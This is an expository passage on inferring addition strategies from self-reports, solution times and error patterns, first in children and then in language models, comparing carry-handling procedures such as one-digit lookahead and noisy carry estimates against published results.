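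Strategies are harder to identify when children use them silently. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, found a way to identify them using problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add 24 and then subtract it, or see that the answer must be 18. The calculation takes a second grader many seconds, while the shortcut takes hardly any time, so researchers can tell from the solution time which one a child used, even if the child reports the other.

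*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes a study of 39 German second graders. The researchers followed the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first session, for eight weekly sessions in all. They counted a child as using the shortcut if the child answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said that no calculation was needed. If the child met the first two criteria but claimed to have added and subtracted the numbers, Siegler and Stern called the strategy the unconscious shortcut.

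Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported using it. Their answers sped up abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds over the three problems before the first unreported use to less than 3 seconds on that problem. Children who practised only on problems where the shortcut worked used it without reporting it on 80% of the three trials just before their first report, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment.

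Siegler's *Unconscious Insights* argues that the children did not lack the words to describe the shortcut, because 80% of them reported it within five trials of first using it and could hardly have learned the words that quickly. It is harder to rule out that some children noticed the shortcut but described the standard calculation because they thought the adult expected it. In that case they used the shortcut consciously. Either way, their reports were wrong in the same direction, since they described the standard calculation when they had done something else.

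Siegler and Roberto Araya later built a simulation that could explain the delay. In it, a strategy becomes reportable only when its number of uses multiplied by its average duration passes a threshold. One calculation lasting 12 seconds counts as much as four shortcuts lasting 3 seconds each, so a quick new strategy will go unreported for a while. They designed the simulation to reproduce the children's behaviour, so its success shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't confirm it.

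Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) gave adults simple arithmetic with instructions that favoured either recall or other strategies. The instructions changed both what people reported and how they performed. Because performance changed too, some people may really have switched strategies and reported the switch accurately, rather than just saying what the experimenter wanted to hear. But even an accurate report may reveal little about how the same person adds when nobody asks. Researchers who use self-reports therefore have to check whether asking for a report changed the person's strategy, as well as whether the report is true.

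### Testing a report against other data

*Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (Metcalfe, 2010) describes a method that Catherine Thevenot and colleagues proposed for identifying strategies without asking people to report them. The method tests people's memory of a problem just after they solve it. Someone who works out 28 + 13 as 28 + 10 + 3 has handled several extra numbers, and so should be slower to recognise the original ones than someone who recalled the answer.

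Metcalfe found that large additions did slow recognition, by 390 milliseconds compared with a task that only required comparing the numbers. But they also slowed people by 162 milliseconds when the next task was to say whether an unrelated number was odd or even. That task doesn't depend on remembering the problem, so a good part of the delay probably came from switching tasks after a hard sum. In further experiments, the memory test failed to detect that adults use calculation more often for simple addition than for simple multiplication. Metcalfe concluded that the test could not replace self-reports. This is a little circular, because much of the evidence for that difference comes from self-reports, the most common way of measuring strategies.

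Other researchers have kept the reports and checked how well they predict performance. Tschentscher and Hauk (2015), in *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, gave adults 152 additions and 138 multiplications. After each one, people said whether they had known the answer or had worked it out in one, two, three or more steps. These ratings predicted solution times at least as well as the size of the numbers did. You can't tell from the numbers alone whether a person knows a shortcut. For example, 9 × 6 has a larger first number than 8 × 6, but it may be quicker for someone who works out 10 × 6 and subtracts 6.

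Two problems may weaken this result. Tschentscher and Hauk left out two of their 21 participants for misusing the rating scale, partly because those two never reported recalling an answer, although their solution times were normal. Excluding people whose ratings look wrong may make ratings in general look more reliable than they are. Also, a person who notices that an answer took a long time may infer that it took three steps. The rating would then predict the time even if the person had no idea how they found the answer.

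Siegler's 1987 test is less open to this objection. A child could notice that an answer was slow and guess "I counted", but that alone would not explain why the times on those trials rose so regularly with the smaller number, or why the pattern was so much weaker on trials with other reports. The reported procedure predicted a detailed pattern of times, and that pattern was strongest on the trials where children said they had used it. This is a much better reason to believe a report than that it sounds sensible or matches what the child learned at school.

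In *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children's problem-solving*, Mistry, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to infer the strategies of 105 second and third graders from their response times and answers, without using the children's reports. They then compared the model's results with those reports, which the children had given separately. The two matched closely on which problems children tend to answer from memory and which they work out, with a correlation of 0.89.

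Inferred and reported strategies agreed much less for individual children. Mistry and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.19 between a child's inferred and reported strategies. But it was only 0.28 between the same child's reports on two different sets of problems, so much of the disagreement may come from children changing strategies between problems and sessions. The study gives stronger support for using reports to learn how children in general handle a problem than for relying on one child's account.

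Response times can be ambiguous too. Adults typically say they just know the answer to 3 + 2, yet their times rise with the size of the numbers even when both are 4 or less. Some psychologists take this as evidence that adults count so quickly and automatically that they don't notice. Others reply that the times don't rise as regularly as counting predicts, and that interference between similar facts in memory explains them well. If both accounts predict slower answers to larger sums, slower answers don't show whether the adults' reports are right.

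A strategy report also makes predictions about errors. Suppose a child who counts on has a 5% chance of a slip at each count. The chance of at least one slip in $n$ counts is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 5% when the smaller number is 1 and about 19% when it is 4. Most of the wrong answers should be too high or too low by one. A child who says "I counted on" but makes as many errors on 8 + 1 as on 5 + 4, with answers scattered widely, has probably given a wrong report. The reverse doesn't hold, because recall can reproduce old counting errors, so a matching pattern of errors is stronger evidence when solution times point the same way.

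Solution times are of little help when a language model writes only the answer. The network performs the same sequence of operations in each pass, so an extra carry doesn't make a pass take longer. Researchers therefore have to rely more on errors than psychologists did with children, and also on experiments on the network's internal activity.

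## What wrong answers would each way of adding produce?

The column algorithm always gives the right answer when followed correctly, so you can't predict a model's particular mistakes just from its statement that it adds by columns. To compare that statement with the model's errors, you also need an assumption about how the procedure fails. For example, the model might drop carries at random, or only in columns that sum to about 10, and these two assumptions predict errors on different problems.

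Other ways of adding can give wrong answers even when every step is followed correctly, because they use too little information or use it imprecisely. Three are specific enough to compare with the column algorithm: guessing each carry from the next column alone, estimating the carry as a noisy quantity, and combining a rough total with an exact last digit.

### Losing carries

Suppose a model adds each column correctly but loses each carry with probability $p$, whatever the column's total. It then gets a sum with $n$ carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$.

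In 4570 + 3450, losing the carry from the tens column gives 7920, and losing only the carry from the hundreds column gives 7020. If the chance $p$ of losing each carry is 5%, the chances are 90.25% for the correct answer, 8020, 5% for 7920, and 4.75% for 7020. A model that errs only by losing carries is always right on sums without carries, and its wrong answers are always too small.

Bie and colleagues make a narrower assumption. They look for "close carry errors", in which a digit is one too small when the column to its right adds up to exactly 10, or one too large when that column adds up to 9. Both totals include any incoming carry. In their simplest model, each such column fails independently with probability $p$ and nothing else goes wrong. This would make sense if the difficult step were judging whether a total has reached 10. The model allows both lost and invented carries, and it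 predicts no errors where a column adds up to 15.

The wrong answer also depends on whether the model misses a carry throughout the sum or only for some digits. If a model writes out its steps and leaves out a carry, the mistake remains in the text for every later step. A model that writes only the answer runs a new pass for each token and may recompute the carries each time. When adding 4570 + 3450, which is 8020, it could miss the tens carry while producing the thousands digit, then include it while producing the hundreds digit, and answer 7020. Missing that carry for both digits would give 7920.

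### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes the answer from the left could guess each incoming carry from the next column alone, which is called one-digit lookahead. Baeumel and colleagues give an exact rule. Let $t$ be the raw column sum of the next column to the right. The model doesn't know the carry into that column, but when it adds $k$ numbers the carry is at most $c_{max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$. It therefore picks one of two values for the outgoing carry, with equal probability:

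$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{or} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

With two numbers, $c_{max}$ is 1, and the two values differ only when $t$ is 9. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the model correctly begins its answer with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the two values are 0 and 1, and the model wrongly begins with 3 half the time.

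A wrong guess affects only one digit, because the model determines each carry separately. On 4570 + 3450, it has to guess the carry into the thousands, but it correctly carries into the hundreds because the tens digits sum to 12. It therefore answers 8020 or 7020, but never 7920. On 4520 + 3410, which has no carries, it answers 8930 instead of 7930 half the time.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, because 18 of the 19 possible raw column sums always give the right digit and the other, 9, gives it half the time. This calculation treats all the sums as equally common, but 9 is the most common, produced by 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. With random digits, the rule should therefore be wrong 5% of the time, almost twice as often as they calculate.

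Adding more numbers makes the next column less informative. With four numbers the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so the model has to guess whenever the next column sums to 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens sum to 28, and the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3.

The coin toss is a separate assumption from the short lookahead. A model that looks only one digit ahead might instead always treat two digits that sum to 9 as producing no carry. It would get every problem like 4520 + 3410 right and every problem like 4570 + 3450 wrong.

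### Estimating the carry with noise

*The Shape of Addition* proposes that a model takes all the columns to the right into account, but imprecisely. The relevant quantity is the carry potential, written $\Phi$, which is the value of all those columns measured in units of the digit being written. If $t_1$ is the raw column sum of the next column to the right, $t_2$ that of the one after it, and so on, then

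$$\Phi = \frac{t_1}{10} + \frac{t_2}{100} + \frac{t_3}{1000} + \dots$$

For the thousands digit of 4520 + 3510, $\Phi$ is 10/10 + 3/100 + 0/1000 = 1.03. You can get the same number more quickly by adding 520 and 510 and dividing by 1,000. The true carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$, here 1.

The model is supposed to perceive $\Phi$ plus some random noise, and to round the result down. The noise follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\delta$ be the fractional part of $\Phi$. The carry comes out too low if the noise is below $-\delta$, and too high if the noise is at least $1-\delta$. If $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the chance of an error is

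$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Errors should therefore be common when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two.

*The Shape of Addition* estimated $\sigma$ at about 0.05 for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, when it added three ten-digit numbers. With that value, the first term for 4520 + 3510 is $Q(0.03/0.05) = Q(0.6)$, or about 27%, and the second is practically zero. For 4520 + 3410, $\Phi$ is 0.93, so the main risk is that noise pushes the estimate above 1, which has a probability of $Q(0.07/0.05) = Q(1.4)$, or about 8%.

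These percentages are only illustrative. The noise grew as more numbers were added, reaching 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five, so it may well be less than 0.05 when a model adds two short numbers. If $\sigma$ were 0.02, the 27% would fall to about 7% and the 8% to about 0.02%. *The Shape of Addition* also found that the first and last digits of an answer don't follow the curve well, and the thousands digit is the first digit here. A test should put the same columns inside longer numbers, such as 624520 + 133510.

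The formula also needs a correction for small values of $\Phi$. For 4000 + 3000, $\Phi$ is exactly 0, so the formula predicts that noise will produce a carry of −1, and the wrong answer 6000, half the time. Treating any negative estimate as no carry is more sensible, and removes the first term whenever $\Phi$ is below 1.

In these experiments the software always chose the most probable token, so the model would give the same answer to 4520 + 3510 every time. The 27% chance describes a group of problems with the same potential, such as 2520 + 5510 and 1610 + 6420, and to measure it you have to test many such problems once each.

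### A rough total and an exact last digit

A model could also add without carrying. One process estimates the total while another works out the last digit exactly, and the model gives the number closest to the estimate that ends in that digit. Anthropic's researchers found a method of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, an estimate of 92 leads to the correct answer, 95, but an estimate of 88 would lead to 85, and one of 101 to 105.

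An estimate that is off by less than 5 still leads to the right answer. If it is off by between 5 and 15, the answer is 10 too high or too low, but its last digit is still right. Carries make no difference to this, so the model should get 31 + 64, which is also 95 but has no carry, wrong as often as 36 + 59 if it estimates both equally well. If the last-digit process fails instead, the answer will be slightly off, such as 94 or 96.

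Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced both kinds of error in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They analysed its internal activity as a combination of waves along the number line. Slow waves favoured all the numbers near the answer. Fast waves, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, favoured numbers with the same parity or last digit as the answer.

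The slow waves mattered mainly in the layers that process each token separately. When Zhou and colleagues removed them there, accuracy fell to 36%. The model made errors of 10, 50 and 100, so the last digit was still right. The fast waves mattered mainly in the attention layers, which bring together information from different tokens. Removing them there reduced accuracy to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

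When models made mistakes without any interference, Zhou and colleagues found that the answer was off by a multiple of 10 in 73% of cases for Phi-2, 93% for GPT-J, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They suggest that the closed models therefore use the same mechanism. But a lost or invented carry also changes the answer by 10, 100 or 1,000, so the other ways of adding would produce such errors too. Errors of 20 or 50 would be better evidence, because missed or invented carries don't produce those amounts in sums of this size. Equal error rates on 36 + 59, which needs a carry, and 31 + 64, which doesn't, would also be better evidence.

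For longer numbers, the errors this method predicts depend on whether the model produces the answer all at once or digit by digit. If a model produced the whole answer to 4520 + 3510 at once, a slightly bad estimate would lead to 8020 or 8040, while 7030 would require an estimate that was off by about 1,000. A model that writes one digit at a time might take the first digit from its estimate, and it would then make most of its first-digit errors on sums near 8000, just as a model with a noisy carry would. The next digit could distinguish a bad estimate from a bad carry. A model that wrote 7 because it had estimated 7980 should continue with 9, whereas a model that had misjudged only the carry should continue with 0.

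### Problems that separate the candidates

You can tell little about which procedure a model uses from its overall accuracy. In long random sums, one-digit lookahead gets 5% of the digits wrong. The noisy estimate with $\sigma$ at 0.05 gets about 4% wrong, and a slightly larger $\sigma$ would raise that to 5%. The column algorithm also reaches 5% if it loses about 9% of its carries. The differences between the procedures appear when you sort the problems by their columns.

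The table gives the chance of a wrong thousands digit, with $p$ at 5% and $\sigma$ at 0.05. It leaves out the rough total, which makes no definite prediction for this digit without a further assumption.

| Problem | Correct answer | Raw column sum of hundreds | Carry potential | Lost carries | One-digit lookahead | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4520 + 3210 | 7730 | 7 | 0.73 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
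| 4820 + 3710 | 8530 | 15 | 1.53 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 4520 + 3510 | 8030 | 10 | 1.03 | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| 4520 + 3410 | 7930 | 9 | 0.93 | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| 4580 + 3350 | 7930 | 8 | 0.93 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4570 + 3450 | 8020 | 9 | 1.02 | 10% | 50% | 34% |

A test made up of problems like 4520 + 3210 couldn't distinguish the procedures, because all three give the right answers. Errors on 4820 + 3710 would point to carries lost at random, since the other two procedures give the correct sum.

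The most informative pair is 4520 + 3410 and 4580 + 3350. The last three digits of the two numbers add up to 930 in both problems, so the carry potential is the same and the noisy estimate should fail equally often. One-digit lookahead has to guess whether to carry into the thousands in the first problem, because the hundreds digits sum to 9. It can rule out a carry in the second, where they sum to 8, because an extra 1 from the tens would only bring them to 9.

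Counting close carry errors would hide this difference. In both problems the hundreds total 9, including any incoming carry, so Bie and colleagues would put an invented carry in either one in the same class. Their class for totals of 10 likewise combines 4520 + 3510, which one-digit lookahead gets right, with 4570 + 3450, where it must guess. In random sums, a little over half of the columns that total 9 or 10 have a raw column sum of 9. Many close carry errors would therefore be compatible with one-digit lookahead but wouldn't establish that a model uses it.

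You can distinguish close carry failures in the column algorithm from a noisy estimate by changing the tens digits. In both 4520 + 3510 and 4550 + 3530, the hundreds digits add up to 10. If the model only has trouble judging whether 10 is enough for a carry, it should fail equally often on both. But the carry potential rises from 1.03 in the first problem to 1.08 in the second, so if the model uses a noisy estimate, its error rate should fall from 27% to about 5%.

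How much of the answer researchers examine also matters. Bie and colleagues classify an answer by its first wrong digit, and *The Shape of Addition* stopped the model as soon as it wrote a wrong digit. This avoids confusing the original mistake with later ones it may have caused. But it treats 7920 and 7020 as the same error on 4570 + 3450, because the first digit of both is wrong. Only the column algorithm readily produces 7920. One-digit lookahead never does, and the noisy estimate would do so only by getting two carries wrong at once, one of them with a potential well away from a whole number.

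### Scoring the candidates

You can score each procedure by the probability it gave to each answer the model produced. This works better than counting how many answers the procedure predicts, because when it predicts a random guess between two equally likely answers, neither one is the predicted answer.

Here are four made-up answers, with the probability of each under the assumptions in the table above.

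| Problem | Model's answer | Lost carries | One-digit lookahead | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4820 + 3710 | 8530 (right) | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 4520 + 3410 | 7930 (right) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 4570 + 3450 | 7020 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 4520 + 3510 | 7030 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.27 |

To compare the procedures, you multiply the probabilities in each column to get a score. After three answers the scores are close, at 0.25 for one-digit lookahead and 0.32 for the noisy estimate. The fourth answer is impossible under one-digit lookahead, so that procedure's score drops to zero. That is too harsh, because any model may occasionally make a mistake unrelated to its usual procedure.

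The remedy is to allow for a small rate of random errors, $\varepsilon$. If $N$ is the number of possible wrong answers and $P(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a procedure gives to answer $y_i$ on problem $x_i$, the score becomes

$$L = \sum_i \log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,P(y_i \mid x_i) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\right]$$

This is called the log-likelihood. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but avoids the tiny numbers that multiplication would produce on a long test. Scores closer to zero are better. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $N$ at 10,000, the scores are about −2.5 for the noisy estimate, −6.1 for lost carries and −15.2 for one-digit lookahead.

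The four answers are about 340,000 times as probable under the noisy estimate as under one-digit lookahead. Nearly all of that ratio comes from a single answer and from the assumption that random errors are spread over 10,000 numbers. If random errors change only one digit, there are about 36 possibilities, and the ratio drops to about 1,200. Researchers should therefore check whether their conclusion holds under a different assumption about random errors.

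The comparison with lost carries is even less secure because it depends on the value of $p$. With $p$ fixed at 5%, the answers are nearly 40 times as probable under the noisy estimate. With $p$ at 50%, the product for lost carries rises to 0.06, close to the 0.09 for the noisy estimate. But such a high rate would predict answers to new problems badly, since the model would have to get half of all sums like 4820 + 3710 wrong. It is therefore better to estimate $p$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ on one set of problems and compute the scores on another.

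*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, advises putting as much effort into fitting the rival models as the favoured one. It also recommends generating artificial data from every model before running the experiment. For addition, you would generate answers using one-digit lookahead and check that this procedure scores best on them. If the noisy estimate often scores better, the test needs different problems. The guide's example includes a model of people who press buttons at random. A similar baseline here would be a procedure that makes errors equally often on every problem.

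A model may also use more than one procedure, as children do. You can then give each procedure $k$ a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, and score the mixture:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(y \mid x)$$

The best weights are those that make the observed answers most probable. *Strategy Estimation in R* (2020) describes the same technique in experimental economics, where researchers estimate what share of players follows each of several strategies in a repeated game. For a language model, the weights are the shares of problems on which it uses each procedure. If the procedure depends on the problem, for example if the model uses one for short numbers and another for long ones, the weights must vary with the problem too.

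### What answers cannot settle

A comparison can only select from the procedures included in it, just as BUGGY can only select from its library of bugs. *Diagnostic task selection for strategy classification in judgment and decision making* (2011) lists the inclusion of the relevant procedures among the conditions for a reliable result, along with suitable problems and protection against overfitting. Suppose a model sometimes shifts one number sideways, adding 45200 instead of 4520 to 3510 and answering 48710. Bie and colleagues call this a misalignment error. None of the procedures described here would produce it, so it would be counted as a random error or, worse, the scores would favour whichever procedure allowed for the most random errors.

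Different procedures can give the same answers on nearly every problem in an ordinary test. A model that looks two digits ahead has to guess only when the next two columns both sum to 9, as in 4594 + 3406. With random digits, that happens 1% of the time, and a model that looks three digits ahead has to guess only 0.1% of the time. According to *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke and Barez described a small network that added five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through four columns. A random test could easily contain no such sums, and the network would then appear to add perfectly.

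Other differences don't show in the answers to any problem. One network could pass carries from right to left, column by column, while another works out all the carries at once. If both lose the same carries equally often, no set of answers will distinguish them. Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, distinguish between the path a person takes on a single problem and the rules that explain their behaviour across many. They note that answers are easier to collect than spoken accounts and can narrow the path down to one or a few possibilities. If a model says that it started with the units and carried, its answers may be evidence that it carried but not that it started with the units.

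Mixtures of procedures create a similar problem. A model that adds perfectly on 70% of problems and uses one-digit lookahead on the other 30% will get 15% of the digits wrong when the next column sums to 9. A model that always looks one digit ahead but guesses those digits correctly 85% of the time will have the same error rate. To tell the two models apart, you would need something else that changes with the procedure, such as a kind of problem on which the first model always uses the same procedure.

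The column algorithm is especially hard to rule out, because you can attach almost any pattern of failures to it. If you said that it loses 27% of carries when the potential is 1.03 and 5% when it is 1.08, it would predict the same thousands digits as the noisy estimate, and those digits couldn't distinguish the two. The claim that a model adds by columns but makes mistakes is testable only if someone says in advance which mistakes. The noise formula is easier to test, since a single value of $\sigma$ fixes the error rate for every potential. When Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted it to the multiplication of two-digit numbers, it matched the errors worse than a flat line.

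All of this depends on the model making enough errors, although a few correct answers can be informative if a procedure predicts frequent mistakes. On some problems, one-digit lookahead has to guess and is right half the time, so a model using it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering ten of them correctly. But the same ten answers cannot rule out lost carries or a noisy estimate, because $p$ or $\sigma$ may be very small. Longer numbers can bring out more errors, but a model may not add 50-digit numbers the same way it adds four-digit ones.

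## What do mistakes in addition reveal?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that the model often failed to carry a 1 when it got a sum wrong. The researchers took this to suggest that GPT-3 was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table". Their argument is somewhat persuasive, because a model that only recalled whole sums from its training text would probably make more varied mistakes.

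A missing carry doesn't show that a model ever carries. Suppose a model had memorised the sums of single digits and wrote only the last digit of each. On 47 + 38, it would write 7 for 4 + 3 and 5 for 7 + 8, giving 75 instead of 85. A child who knows the column algorithm but forgets to carry the 1 gives the same answer. To tell the model from the child, you need to know whether the carry is missing every time.

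### Errors that follow the tokens

Later models made errors that no child would make, because the errors depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the numbers being added become 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer becomes 118, 315, 36. The answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, so its groups don't cover the same columns as their groups.

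Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, changed how digits were grouped by adding commas. In 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536, each group in the answer covers the same columns as the corresponding groups in the numbers being added. With eight worked examples in the prompt, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so the gain can't be due to commas looking familiar. Separators that grouped digits from the left didn't help.

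Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only about 8% of the sums right when the answer had more digits than either number being added. Apart from a few unusable answers, every wrong answer began with three correct digits and had a wrong fourth digit, which is the first digit of the second token. The fourth digit was off by one slightly more often than by other amounts, but its value varied widely.

Singh and Strouse note that cognitive scientists often treat such regular errors as evidence of a systematic process, and they suspect that some algorithm produces these. The evidence is weaker than for a child's bug, which predicts the digits of the wrong answer, because this pattern predicts only where the wrong digit will be. Consistent difficulty finding the right digits inside the groups could also produce it. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well when it first copied the problem out with commas as when it was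 given the problem with commas. It improved less when it used commas only in its answer, so the trouble seems to have been in reading the problem.

The other errors look more like failures to carry. Singh and Strouse found 81 errors in the 2,200 sums that either used commas or had an answer with no more digits than the longer of the two numbers. In 77 of these errors a digit was off by one, and in 75 that digit was the last in its token, which receives a carry from the next token.

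Accuracy didn't fall as the number of carries between columns rose. This seems to be evidence against a column algorithm that loses carries at random, but a trend would be hard to see with so few errors. Also, if the model added whole groups of digits, only carries between groups would matter. The sum 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 needs three carries between columns and none between groups.

### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

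Bie and colleagues looked for both kinds of error, misplaced digits and faulty carries, in larger models. They gave each model the same 10,000 sums, made from 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They counted a response as correct if any number in it was the right answer.

No setting for hidden reasoning was reported, so some errors from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may come from steps that nobody saw. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B made the same kinds of error without writing hidden steps, so such errors don't require them. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and their error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

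Bie and colleagues first set aside answers that were at least 50% too long, some of which ran to thousands of digits. To detect misalignment errors, they shifted one number left or right by up to ten places, added, and checked whether the first six digits of the sum matched those of the model's answer. With 20 possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit openings, a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. If the answer didn't match, they checked whether its first wrong digit was a close carry error.

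| Model | Misalignment and close carry errors, as a share of all errors | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | varied in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

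If the first wrong digit were random, it would count as a close carry error only about 2% of the time. This estimate assumes long random sums, in which about 9.5% of columns total 9 and another 9.5% total 10, including any incoming carry.

A column algorithm that lost carries regardless of the total wouldn't produce many close carry errors either. A column that produces a carry can total anything from 10 to 19, and in random sums only 19% of these totals are exactly 10. But when Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong digits by the total of the next column, the two close carry combinations were much more common than any other. Carries lost at random therefore can't be the main source of these errors.

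They also tested whether close carries fail independently, each with probability $p$. If so, a sum with $n$ close carries is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 5%, a sum with 15 close carries is correct 46% of the time. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15, typically about 75 digits long, and chose $p$ to match each model's success rate on them. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first failure. If failures are independent, the chance of getting exactly $i$ right before the first failure is $p(1-p)^i$.

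Gemma 3 27B matched this prediction closely, and the other models less so. Several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry, and their answers were generally more accurate towards the right.

Independent failures are compatible with many ways of adding. A person who adds by columns and sometimes misjudges a total of 10 would produce them, and so would a model that works out each carry separately for each token. The better accuracy at the right-hand end also does little to distinguish between these procedures, because those digits have few columns to their right, which makes the carry easier to get right whether the model looks ahead or works from the units.

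### Looking one digit ahead

One-digit lookahead makes a more specific prediction, which Baeumel and colleagues tested on small open-weight models. They wrote five sets of 100 sums of two three-digit numbers, and the sets differ in where the carries occur. The table compares the number of wrong hundreds digits in each set, from the first version of their study, with the numbers predicted by one-digit lookahead and by a noisy estimate of the carry. The noisy-estimate predictions assume random digits within each set and use a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.03, chosen to fit the results.

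| Carries | Example | One-digit lookahead | Noisy estimate | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the units to the tens only | 236 + 125 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From the units, through tens digits that sum to 9 | 246 + 155 | 50 | 24 | 19 | 23 |
| From the tens to the hundreds | 252 + 163 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None, but the tens digits sum to 9 | 256 + 142 | 50 | 15 | 14 | 29 |

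Nearly all the errors occur where the tens digits sum to 9, as lookahead predicts, but there are fewer of them than a model would make by guessing from the tens column alone, even with a bias toward carrying or not carrying. Such a model couldn't distinguish 246 + 155, where the units produce a carry, from 256 + 142, where they don't, because the tens digits sum to 9 in both. If it always carried into the hundreds, it would get every sum of the first kind right and every sum of the second kind wrong. Whatever its bias, its error rates on the two kinds should add up to about 100%. They add up to 33% for Gemma-7B and 52% for Mistral-7B, so both models must often have used the units digits as well.

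The noisy estimate comes much closer for Gemma-7B. For Mistral-7B, it predicts only about half the errors on sums like 256 + 142. The comparison somewhat favours the noisy estimate, because it has an adjustable parameter, $\sigma$, and lookahead has none.

A later version of the study used newer models. Baeumel and colleagues treat lookahead as an upper limit on accuracy. They put the limit at 97.4% for the first digit when two numbers are added, although it is 95% for random digits. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, above that limit. They suggest that this model tends to carry in ambiguous cases, but that wouldn't raise its overall accuracy much, since about half the sums whose tens digits add up to 9 need no carry.

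The case for lookahead is stronger when models add more numbers, because a model using it then has to guess more often. With random digits, each extra number lowers the accuracy limit by five percentage points. The table compares both versions of the limit with the first-digit accuracy that Baeumel and colleagues measured when the prompt had no worked example.

| Numbers added | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
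|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead, all column sums equally common | 97.4% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 77.3% |
| Lookahead, random digits | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | 97.1% | 85.1% | 83.4% | 80.4% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 87.8% | 79.2% | 72.3% | 64.3% |

Lookahead predicts the rough size of the decline without any value fitted to the data. The noisy estimate needs a fitted $\sigma$, which has to grow with each extra number to match the decline. But lookahead doesn't strictly limit accuracy here either. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemma-7B got 96.5% of first digits right for three numbers and 90.7% for four, above both versions of the limit. With seven or more numbers and no worked example, both models fell far below the limit. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that such long sums are rare in training text.

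Llama-3 reads and writes digits in groups of three, and it made almost no errors on the five sets, where the whole answer is one token. In six-digit sums such as 111382 + 111634 = 223016, the last digit of the answer's first group (the 3 in 223) depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through hundreds digits that sum to 9. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Like GPT-3.5, Llama-3 had difficulty when a carry had to cross from one token to another.

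Baeumel and colleagues also looked for the lookahead inside Gemma-2-9B. They recorded the activity of neurons linked to the tens digit while the model processed 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. They then inserted this activity while the model processed 347 + 231. The probability of the correct hundreds digit, 5, fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by about 49.

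So the model uses information about the next column's carry when it writes a digit. The experiment didn't test whether it can also use columns further to the right. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found that a few attention heads (parts of the attention layers) controlled carrying. Each handled carries of a different length, which suggests that a model can look more than one digit ahead.

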